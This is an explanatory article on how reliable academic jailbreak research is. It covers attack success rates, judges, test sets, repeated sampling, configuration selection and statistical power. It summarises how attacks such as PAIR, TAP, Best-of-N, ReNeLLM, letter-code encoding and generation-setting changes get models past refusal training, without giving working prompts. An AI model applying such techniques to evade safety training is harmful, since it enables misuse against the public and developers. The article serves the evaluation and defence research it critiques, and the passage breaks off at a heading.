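# How reliable is academic research on jailbreaking AI models? Sample sizes, replication and publication incentives

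## What a jailbreak paper does and what it reports

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets an AI language model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The input may be a single message, a long conversation, or a string of characters that a computer program found by trial and error. Academic researchers have devised and tested jailbreaks since late 2022. Most of their papers lead with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack counted as successful. Companies that build models run the same public test sets, partly so that others can compare the companies' results with the academic ones.

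Some people in the field doubt that these percentages can support strong conclusions. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) argues that small test sets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

### Refusal, and the research on getting around it

A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that without further training, a model would answer a malicious question as completely and directly as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, usually by adjusting the model towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many commercial products also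 have filters outside the model that screen inputs and outputs. When researchers download a model and run it themselves, their experiments usually test only the trained refusal.

This refusal is a learned tendency, and it can fail on inputs unlike those used in training. Attackers have recast requests as fiction, translated them into languages that are rare in the training data, and used a second model to rephrase them repeatedly until the target model complies.

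The early attempts were written by hand and appeared soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Writing them by hand was slow, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes how research moved to automated methods. In a landmark paper from July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues used a program to search for one piece of text that would make a model attempt to comply with many different harmful requests. More recently, some research has shifted to agents, which are models that plan, use software tools and keep a memory between steps. *SoK*, a survey of this work by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), found that an agent's final answer can look safe while its planning or tool use does not.

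Researchers have published hundreds of papers on jailbreaking, and the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise count. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 258 from the period between ChatGPT's launch and 1 November 2024. Twelve of these introduced benchmarks, meaning shared tests for others to use. The other 246 came from four curated lists on the code-hosting site GitHub and exclude surveys, so the true total for those two years is almost certainly higher. The same paper counted nearly 50,000 papers on language model safety in general over that period. A newer search by Mia and colleagues, last updated in August 2026, found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defences, which screening reduced to 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences. These final figures count methods rather than papers, so they can't be compared directly with the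 258.

### A typical experiment

Most of these papers follow the same sequence of steps. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, and one of their results illustrates the sequence.

The researchers first choose base requests, which are harmful requests before any attack is applied. This paper used 50, including one for a letter to someone's employer making false accusations. The researchers then apply the attack to each request. Here, the attack was an automated search, loosely modelled on natural selection, that varied and recombined candidate prompts over 100 rounds. Finally, they send each finished prompt to the target model, the model under attack, and save its response. The target was Vicuna-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and each request got one final response.

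The next step is to decide which responses count as successes. Researchers call whatever does this the judge, and it may be a person, a rule that looks for stock phrases of refusal, a trained classifier or another language model. Nguyen and colleagues used several judges. The relevant one here was a language model with written instructions to check whether each response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. A response counted as a success if its combined score was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

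The attack success rate follows by simple division. Write J = 1 when the judge counts the response to a request as a success and J = 0 when it does not. For n requests,

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

The judge passed 32 of the 50 responses, so the rate was 32/50, or 64%.

Taken alone, the 64% overstates the attack's effect, because Vicuna was willing to answer some of the requests anyway. When the researchers sent it the 50 base requests with no attack, the same judge counted 12 of the responses as successes. The choice of target model matters even more. The same attack succeeded on 23 of the 50 requests against Qwen3-8B, another small downloadable model, and on none against Llama 2-7B. The attack therefore has no single success rate. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), whose *Jailbreak Foundry* is a system for rebuilding published attacks and running them side by side, treat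 the rate as a joint result of the test set, the target model, the judge and the rules of the experiment.

The judge is part of the definition of a successful jailbreak. Chao and colleagues formally define the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which the judge, given the model's response to P and the harmful goal G, returns "true". A paper's standard for success is therefore as strict as its judge. Huang and colleagues compared the criteria in seven well-known studies and found little agreement. In one study, a response only had to lack the usual words of refusal. In others, it had to answer the question, be harmful, or break a particular company's usage policy. Judges also make mistakes in applying their own criteria.

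### The test sets

Four collections of base requests recur throughout the literature. Beyer and colleagues list the sizes below, which count only text requests.

| Test set | Year | Harmful requests | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Short instructions covering a range of harms |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 400 | 200 plain requests, 100 with accompanying background text, 100 for copyrighted material |
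| StrongREJECT | 2024 | 313 | Detailed questions with factually checkable answers |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 | Ten categories of misuse; 55 new requests, 45 from earlier sets |

AdvBench comes from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, who describe it as 500 requests, although later tables list 520. HarmBench has 510 requests in full, including 110 that involve images. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced StrongREJECT in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They wanted questions specific enough that a judge could tell a useful answer from an empty one.

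The four sets are not fully independent. Of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it. An attack that does well on both AdvBench and JailbreakBench has therefore been tested partly on the same requests.

AdvBench, the oldest of the four, has also been the most popular. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers that were highly cited or had appeared at leading conferences. At least 23 of them used all or part of AdvBench. The survey team suspects that AdvBench stays popular because new papers must use it to be comparable with earlier ones.

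Papers often test only part of AdvBench. At least nine of the papers in that survey used a subset of 50, 64 or 100 requests, and Beyer and colleagues cite work on various test sets that used as few as 40. One good reason is that AdvBench contains near-duplicates, which earlier researchers removed when they selected the 50 requests used in the Vicuna experiment. Another is that some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations by the target model for every request. But Beyer and colleagues found that many papers explain their selection poorly or not at all, and in those cases a reader cannot tell whether two papers that each tested 50 requests used the same 50.

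### Reliability, validity and what a paper may claim

A measurement can lack reliability, which is how little it changes when repeated, or validity, which is how well it captures what it is said to measure. A thermometer on a wall that gets the afternoon sun might show about 38 degrees at three o'clock on every clear day in July, and a second reading a minute later would agree with the first. Its readings are reliable, but they are a poor measure of the air temperature because they mostly reflect sunshine on the casing.

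An attack success rate can be unreliable, or it can measure the wrong thing. It is unreliable if a second run of the same experiment gives 50% where the first gave 64%. A rule that searches for refusal phrases will always give the same rate on the same saved responses, but it doesn't check whether they contain anything harmful. More requests and more runs make a rate more reliable, but they don't fix a rule that measures the wrong thing.

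How much either failure matters depends on what the researchers want to conclude. Jailbreak papers make three kinds of claim, often in the same abstract, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

One real success is enough to show that an attack works at all, as long as the model refuses the same request in its plain form. Nguyen and colleagues note that such an example demonstrates a weakness without showing how consistently the attack succeeds. The claim's validity depends on whether the response really gave the harmful help requested, and the size of the test set hardly matters.

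To show that one attack beats another, researchers need a fair comparison, with the same requests, target model, judge and number of attempts. Published success rates seldom allow one. Fang and colleagues give the example of two attacks with reported rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. The lower rate comes from AdvBench requests put to GPT-4 and the higher one from JailbreakBench requests put to GPT-4o, so the gap doesn't show which attack is stronger. When Mazeika and colleagues tabulated ten earlier papers on automated attacks in 2024, they found at least nine different ways of running the test. Reliability also matters for these comparisons, because a small lead can disappear when someone repeats the experiment.

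Papers on defences also claim that one model is safer than another, since they compare a model with a protected version of itself. Mia and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate against the protected version can mislead, because newer models refuse many harmful requests even without the defence. Only the improvement over the unprotected model can be credited to the defence.

Comparing two models is harder still. Researchers have no agreed measure of how hard a model is to break, so they usually run a collection of existing attacks and see which model the attacks break less often. The result then depends on which attacks they choose. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on ten models with one test set and one judge, which removes most of the usual obstacles to comparison. GPT-5.1 was far safer than the much older GPT-4 against six attacks that revise their prompts based on the target's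 replies. These succeeded 26.8% of the time on average against GPT-5.1 and 71.5% against GPT-4. But GPT-5.1 was no safer against five attacks that try many independent variants of a prompt without using the replies, which averaged 50.9% against GPT-5.1 and 45.0% against GPT-4.

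## What the success rate is a rate of

An attack success rate of 50% can mean that a model complied with half of the requests when the attacker tried each one once. It can also mean that half of the requests drew at least one harmful response in several hundred tries. Papers report both figures under the same name, and a reader who doesn't know which one a paper used can't judge how strong the attack is.

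A reported number's estimand is the quantity it is meant to estimate. If 52% of the 1,000 people in a poll favour a candidate, the estimand is the share of all voters who do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which attack is stronger or which model is safer lack support, because the success rates behind them have different estimands or measure them badly.

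To define what a jailbreak experiment estimates (its estimand), researchers must decide which responses a perfect judge would count as harmful, which population of harmful requests the test set represents, and what the attacker can see, change and spend. They also need a rule for turning several attempts at one request into a single verdict. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attacker reached the goal, and one request may have taken many attacks. The rule is easy to overlook because the term sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers can raise the rate by choosing a more generous rule, without improving the attack.

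### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues base their argument on an imaginary drug trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on standard care. More of the first group clearly survived, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is assuming that the difference would hold for patients outside the trial, and that three-year survival is a good enough measure of "better" when treatments also differ in side effects and cost.

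Their first premise is that a claim that one attack is better or one model is safer has the same structure. It goes beyond the responses the researchers collected, so it is about estimands, and the observed rates are only evidence for it.

The second premise, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, is that the quantities being estimated must be comparable. Suppose the trial had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Doctors would reject the comparison however many patients took part, since people have less time to die in two years than in three. A confidence interval would not help either, because it expresses only the uncertainty from having a limited sample.

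The third premise is that each rate must validly measure its estimand. The test requests have to represent the harmful requests the researchers care about, and the judge has to apply the intended standard of success. The paper concludes that the rates can be meaningfully compared if the estimands are comparable and the measurements are valid.

A high success rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe when few of the test requests clearly break a usage policy. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested 17 attacks on eight models with 160 requests, all meant to break AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy from around that time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy in one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted,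 partly because many only asked whether the model was able to do something.

The premises are hard to dispute, but it is less certain how often published comparisons violate them, because the paper relies on detailed cases and doesn't count failures across the literature. It does report that the papers reviewed often defined the success rate ambiguously, and that the code released with them often left out the calculation.

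### One try or many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A one-shot rate is the success rate when each request gets one scored response. In a best-of-K rate, a request counts as a success if any of its K responses succeeds.

The relation between the two is simple for a single request. Let p be the chance that any one response succeeds, and assume that p stays fixed and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

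1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If p is 0.01, the model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries on average. Over 392 tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

| Responses to the request (K) | Chance of at least one success when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The attack is equally effective per attempt in every row.

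For a whole test set, the best-of-K rate also depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. If each of 100 requests succeeds 1% of the time, the expected one-shot rate is 1%, and the expected rate with 392 tries per request is about 98%. If one of the 100 requests always succeeds and the other 99 never do, both rates are 1%. Putting a published average one-shot rate into the formula therefore gives only an upper limit on the best-of-K rate. The formula also doesn't describe attacks that are adjusted after each refusal, because their chance of success changes between tries.

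Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues consider a hypothetical judge that wrongly passes 1% of unsuccessful responses. If its errors are independent and it scores 50 responses per request, it will count the attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests even if every response was useless. A judge that is accurate enough for scoring single attempts may therefore be far too lenient for a best-of-50 rate.

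### A comparison of 392 responses with one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main case study is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, *Catastrophic jailbreak of open-source LLMs via exploiting generation*. It introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a downloadable model from Meta, the attack had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the automated search for adversarial text that Zou and colleagues had published a few months earlier. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

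The new attack had many more chances to succeed than the older one. For the new attack, the researchers sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and a separately trained classifier labeled it a success or failure. The older attack ran for 500 steps on each request, but the researchers used only the text from the final step to generate a single response, which they then scored.

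So 0.89 is close to a best-of-392 rate, while 0.31 is a one-shot rate. As the formula shows, at least one of 392 tries would almost always succeed, even on a request with a 1% chance per try. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test could have scored responses to 392 of the 500 texts that the older attack produced along the way. They don't claim that the older attack would have done better, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether it would have.

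They also tested the effect of the generation settings alone, collecting 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at around 0.2 under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choices are). The best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the output became more random.

At higher temperatures, many requests that had been fairly likely to succeed became less so, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, so the average stayed about the same. But a small chance on each try becomes a large one over 49 tries, so the best-of-49 rate rose. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature. The settings therefore had some effect of their own there, though repeated sampling still accounts for much of the headline figure.

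### Asking the plain request again

If many tries can produce a high success rate without any clever technique, an attack that uses many tries needs a suitable baseline. Papers often compare such an attack with the plain request asked once. Chu and colleagues did this in their survey and found a baseline success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat, the lowest rate among their eight models.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 requests to the same model, without any attack, and sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the survey's 17 attacks had reached 88% (±4 points) on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. Repeated sampling therefore did about as well as the strongest attack and better than most of the others.

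The comparison is only approximate. The two teams used different judges, and although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses, differences in scoring could easily produce a five-point gap. The number of attempts may also differ. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the survey's figures as the best of about 50 tries, but Chu and colleagues describe generating one response for each candidate prompt and sampling 50 per request for one particular method. Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, so both 0.83 and 0.88 probably include answers that no company would object to.

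A newer experiment avoids two of these problems by using more plainly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 100 responses to each. When they asked only once, none of the 50 requests succeeded under any of their judges. With 100 tries, their strictest automated judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and one author put the figure at about 42% after an informal reading. More lenient judges gave 80% and 100%, partly because they passed incoherent text. The true figure is uncertain, but it is clearly well above zero.

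Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the plain request the same number of tries as the attack, under the same settings, and also reporting the result of asking once. The difference in success rate between the attack and the repeated plain request is the effect of the altered prompt. An attack that reaches 88% in 50 tries has added little if the plain request reaches 83%, but a great deal if it reaches 5%.

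### Reporting the best configuration

Many attacks have parameters that the researcher must choose, such as a template for the instructions or a number of rounds. Trying several configurations and reporting the best also gives an attack more chances, and researchers have publication incentives to do this. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured the effect on 100 requests from HarmBench.

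One of their cases was PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly revises the prompt based on the target's replies. They tested three instruction templates, each with one, two or three rounds of revision. Against Mistral-7B, a small downloadable model, the best of these nine configurations succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the average across all nine was 39.7%. With three rounds of revision, the attack succeeded on 88% of the requests if success with any of the three templates counted.

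These three figures measure different things. The 69% figure is the success rate for an attacker who always uses the best configuration, 39.7% is for one who picks a configuration at random, and 88% is for one who tries every template on every request. Papers also disagree on what to call these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "top-1" can mean either the rate of the single template that works best across the whole test set or a rate that allows a different prompt for each request.

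Maple and colleagues propose reporting all three, together with a measure of how far the best configuration stands above the average:

(best rate − average rate) / best rate

PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B, averaged over configurations, is 42.5%. Much of the gap between this average and the best result comes from the number of rounds. When all three templates had three rounds, their average was 59%, only ten points below the best. An average over configurations depends on which ones the researchers included, and it is hard to interpret when some allow more attempts than others.

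Their more dramatic case was an attack that teaches the model a letter code and then sends the request in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 configurations reached 81%, the average was 15.9%, and every request succeeded with at least one configuration. But the 81% configuration left all 26 letters unchanged, so it encoded nothing and was close to a plain request with some extra text in front. Without a matching test of plain requests, nobody can tell how much of the 81% was due to the attack. Among the 30 configurations that did change some letters, the highest rate was 28%. Reporting only the 81% would have badly misled readers about how well the code worked.

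One objection is that attackers will use whatever works best, so the best configuration's success rate is the one that matters. Maple and colleagues accept this and want to keep the best rate, but they argue that it can also understate the danger, since an attacker who tries several configurations will succeed on requests that the best one misses. The best rate can also be too high if researchers choose the best configuration and measure its success on the same requests. Some of its lead may be luck, and its rate on new requests will then tend to be lower.

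### Comparing attacks at equal numbers of calls

Researchers can correct for unequal attempts by giving every attack the same number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 attacks that need no access to a model's internal workings. It counted each response generated by the target model as one target call. An attack succeeds on a request within B target calls if any of the first B responses passes the judge, so each attack gets a curve of success rates from 1 call to 100.

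They chose calls to the target model because every such attack must make them and anyone can count them. Companies also restrict these calls through usage limits, abuse detection and account suspensions. Computation is another possible measure, but outsiders can't determine it for commercial models.

The table gives the average success rate of four of the attacks across five target models, on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

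| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (a second model rewrites the request) | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP (a second model runs a branching search) | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N (random small changes to the text) | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt repeatedly) | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

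ReNeLLM ranked first at every number of calls tested, but the order of the other attacks changed. TAP was ahead of Best-of-N at five calls, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100. PAIR ranked last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

The ranking of two attacks also reversed when He and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 HarmBench requests. With five calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%, but with 100 calls TAP succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%. A paper that gave TAP 100 calls and Best-of-N five would have reported a 48-point lead for TAP, even though Best-of-N does better when both get 100. Nguyen and colleagues also saw two attacks swap places when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

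Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model can take different amounts of effort. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM passed a 60% success rate on JailbreakBench with one target call per request, but it also needed about 17 calls to the attacker's own model. PAIR needed 13 target calls and only about seven calls to the attacker's model. The method also leaves out the effort of writing templates by hand, and it doesn't yet cover attacks that take place over several turns of a conversation.

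Judge errors could also inflate these results, because He and colleagues used one automated judge for the comparisons and stopped at the first response it passed. If that judge wrongly passed 1% of responses, as in the earlier example, it would count a useless attack as successful on about 63% of requests after 100 calls. Its real error rate may be lower, but such errors are more likely to inflate the high figures at the right of the table than those at the left. The uncertainty ranges on the curves account only for the choice of requests, not for judge disagreement or variation between runs.

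### The case for counting many tries

A best-of-K rate is still a legitimate measure. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that it is usually more realistic, since attackers can automate thousands of attempts and may need only one to work. On this view, a one-shot rate understates the danger.

Their experiments also show why the success rate after one try is a poor guide to the rate after many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text succeeded on fewer requests than a trained attack model after one try each, but on more by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of 159 HarmBench requests and the trained model on 75.2%.

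Running 1,000 tries per request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to predict the result from fewer. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, when the number of tries, K, is large, the share of requests on which every try has failed shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), where α is estimated from the early tries. If α is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many tries cuts that share to about 40% of its previous value. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, against 12.0 for a simpler method that applied the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ to each request's observed rate. This is a good result, but it covers three attacks on two models, and the fitted values apply only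 to the combination of attack, target, judge and test set used to estimate them.

A best-of-K rate is therefore legitimate when the paper states K and uses the same K for everything it compares. The drug trial would have been sound if it had measured survival at two years in both groups, or at three years in both. A curve like those in *Fair ASR* is even better, because readers can look up the success rate at the budget of the attacker they have in mind.

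It is less clear which budgets are realistic. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, note that every additional call gives a company another opportunity to detect the attack and intervene. They propose giving less credit to slow successes. A success that took k extra calls, out of a maximum of N, earns

1 − 0.2 × (k/N)²

so an immediate success counts in full and one that used the whole budget counts as 0.8. In their tests PAIR always used its full budget, and its score fell by exactly a fifth on all three target models, for example from 60% to 48%. The size of that reduction comes entirely from the weight of 0.2, which Menon and Cheng chose themselves. To set it on evidence, researchers would need to know how many attempts an attacker typically makes before a company's monitoring stops them.

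## Small test sets, missing confidence intervals and statistical power

Readers can learn very little from a comparison of two attacks if researchers tested them on too few requests, even if both attacks had the same number of tries against the same model and the same judge scored them. Fifty harmful requests are a sample of the many an attacker might make, and a different fifty would probably have given a different success rate. Statisticians call this variation sampling error.

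### The margin of error on one rate

Suppose an attack would succeed on a share p of all the requests that researchers might have tested, and they draw n of them at random. The observed rate will typically miss p by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is the standard error. With p = 0.5 and n = 150 it is 0.041, or about four percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many requests.

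A confidence interval expresses this error as a range. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method includes every true rate under which the observed result would not be too unlikely. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150 requests. The lower end of the interval is the true rate at which 75 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 75 or fewer would. The interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a reported success rate of 50% is compatible with any true rate in that range.

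| Requests tested | Exact 95% interval for an observed rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 40 | 34% to 66% |
| 50 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 150 | 42% to 58% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |
| 520 | 46% to 54% |

The small test sets at the top are common. Beyer and colleagues list subsets ranging from 40 to 159 requests. The 64% result from the Vicuna experiment by Nguyen and colleagues has an exact confidence interval of about 49% to 77%.

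Confidence intervals are narrower when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, but the shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors is unreliable there. For 49 successes in 50, it gives a range of 94% to 102%, while the exact interval is 89% to 99.9%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen prompts, uses the Wilson interval instead because several of its rates are near 0% or 100%.

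All these methods assume that the requests are a random sample from some larger population. Real test sets aren't, since researchers write the requests or pick them from earlier collections. Beyer and colleagues add that models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next and that real requests may differ from those in the test set, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than a published interval shows. Researchers who test all 520 AdvBench requests and want to know only about those 520 have no sampling error, but their result doesn't extend to other requests.

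### Telling two attacks apart

Comparing two rates is harder than measuring one, because both contain error. Suppose attack A succeeds on 30 of 50 requests (60%) and attack B on 35 of another 50 (70%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.095

and the 95% interval for B's lead is 10 points plus or minus about 19, or −9 to +29 points. The data are compatible with B being far better and also with A being somewhat better. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this interval excludes zero. An equivalent rule, or nearly so, uses the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the attacks were equally good, and requires it to be below 0.05.

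Now suppose that B really is ten points better. The chance that an experiment of this size will find a significant difference is its statistical power, and here it is only about 18%. More than four out of five such experiments would miss a real ten-point lead. To reach the conventional target of 80% power, the number of requests for each attack must be about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

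where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and 7.85 comes from combining the 5% significance threshold with the 80% target. For 60% and 70% the answer is about 350 requests per attack, seven times as many as in the example.

Low power also inflates the results that do reach significance. With 50 requests per attack, the observed gap has to be about 19 points before the confidence interval excludes zero. If the true gap is ten points, any experiment that detects it will show a gap nearly twice that size or larger.

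In the *Fair ASR* experiments on 200 HarmBench requests, TAP's early lead over Best-of-N is well established, but Best-of-N's later lead is less certain. TAP led by 17 percentage points after five calls, with a confidence interval of roughly 7 to 27 points if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 4.5 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 9 on the same assumption.

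### Using the same requests for both attacks

The calculation above treats the two groups of requests as unrelated, but researchers often run both attacks on the same requests, so they can compare the outcomes request by request. Requests that are easy for every attack or hard for every attack provide little evidence about which attack is better, and they drop out of this paired comparison.

The usual way to compare two attacks, A and B, on the same requests is McNemar's test. It counts the requests on which only A succeeded and those on which only B did, known as discordant pairs. If the attacks were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

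How much pairing saves depends on how often the two attacks have different outcomes. If d is the share of discordant requests and g is the true gap, 80% power takes about

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

requests. For true rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Share of requests on which the outcomes differ | Requests needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 46% (the two attacks' outcomes are unrelated) | about 350 |
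| 30% | about 230 |
| 20% | about 150 |
| 10% (A never succeeds where B fails) | about 70 |

Two attacks that exploit the same weakness tend to succeed on the same requests, so pairing can cut the required number of requests by half or more. Even with pairing, the difference in the 50-request example isn't statistically significant. B succeeded on five more requests than A, so the strongest evidence for B would be five requests where only B succeeded and none where only A did. If the two attacks were equally effective, all five would favour the same attack 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold.

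*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their authorisation, has only 45 scenarios, so it runs each one under several conditions and compares the paired results. It lists the smallest detectable difference for each plausible number of discordant pairs, which are scenarios whose outcome changes between two conditions. At least six scenarios must change, all in the same direction, for the exact test to reach significance, so with 45 scenarios no difference smaller than 13 percentage points can be statistically significant.

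A paired comparison requires each attack's outcome on every request. Most results tables give only the overall rates, so readers can't tell whether two attacks succeeded on the same 30 requests or on very different ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* compares aggregate rates with a chi-squared test for two proportions, which ignores pairing and so usually wastes information if the conditions share requests.

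### How often papers report uncertainty

Beyer and colleagues write that safety evaluations rarely report uncertainty. This is a specialist judgement that they don't support with a count. No one seems to have published a count of how many jailbreak papers give confidence intervals or significance tests.

The closest evidence covers language model benchmarks in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, mostly from leading conferences, and found that statistical tests were rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cites that review as finding them in 16% of the articles. The rate for jailbreak papers could be higher or lower, although they come from much the same research community and appear at many of the same conferences.

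Machine learning papers often left out confidence intervals and significance tests before research on jailbreaking began. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) describes a text search of all 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017, a major machine learning conference. About 180 seemed to contain experiments. The phrase "confidence interval" appeared in 11, and terms from hypothesis testing, such as "p-value", appeared in 11 others. Some of these 22 papers may have mentioned a term without using the method.

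Some conferences now ask researchers whether they report uncertainty. The checklist in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) includes a question about error bars or other information on statistical significance. The researchers answered that they had none but had run extensive experiments across many attacks and settings. Testing against many attacks helps, since a defence that wins against ten different attacks is less likely to have been lucky than one that wins against a single attack. But it doesn't show whether a three-point difference in one column of results could be due to chance, and if every column uses the same 50 requests, an unrepresentative selection affects them all.

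*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) presents ReFuse, a detector that reads a model's internal activity and rejects suspicious requests before the model answers. ReFuse combines the scores of two classifiers. On one model, LLaDA-8B, nine attacks succeeded 3.31% of the time on average against ReFuse, 3.74% against a simpler rule that rejects a request if either classifier flags it, and 11.27% against one classifier alone. The main results table gives rates to two decimal places but no confidence intervals. The claim that ReFuse beats the simpler rule needs them, because the difference is only 0.43 percentage points, while the claim that it beats the single classifier doesn't, because that difference is about 8 points.

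The percentages fit test sets of 175 to 180 requests per attack, so 3.31% and 3.74% correspond to about 53 and 60 successes in roughly 1,600 attempts. Chance could easily produce that difference. ReFuse did better than the simpler rule against three attacks, worse against one, and the same against the other five. The eight-point improvement over the single classifier and the fall from 63.29% with no defence are both far too large for sampling error to explain. ReFuse's main advantage over the simpler rule would have to be that it refuses fewer harmless requests, but the evidence for that is also thin. Of 180 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, ReFuse refused 28 (15.56%) and the simpler rule refused 36 (20.00%).

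Large laboratories face the same problem when they rely on public test sets. In 2024 Guan and colleagues reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than existing models did. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the public data alone could support this claim for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts they estimated by measuring the published graph.

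| Public test set | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) | 274 (87.5%) | 247 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| XSTest (250 harmless requests) | 232 (92.8%) | 222 (88.8%) | 0.12 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, so these two test sets can't establish both improvements. Beyer and colleagues stress that the original conclusion remains sound because OpenAI also used larger internal test sets, which outside researchers don't have.

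Their check treats the two models' answers as separate samples, even though both models answered the same prompts. A paired test on XSTest would have found a significant difference if the models' outcomes differed on 20 or fewer of the 250 prompts, which is possible for two models that each got around 90% right. The graph doesn't give the outcomes for individual prompts, which might have settled the question, so the public evidence on harmless requests remains inconclusive.

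### Detecting a change in a rare failure

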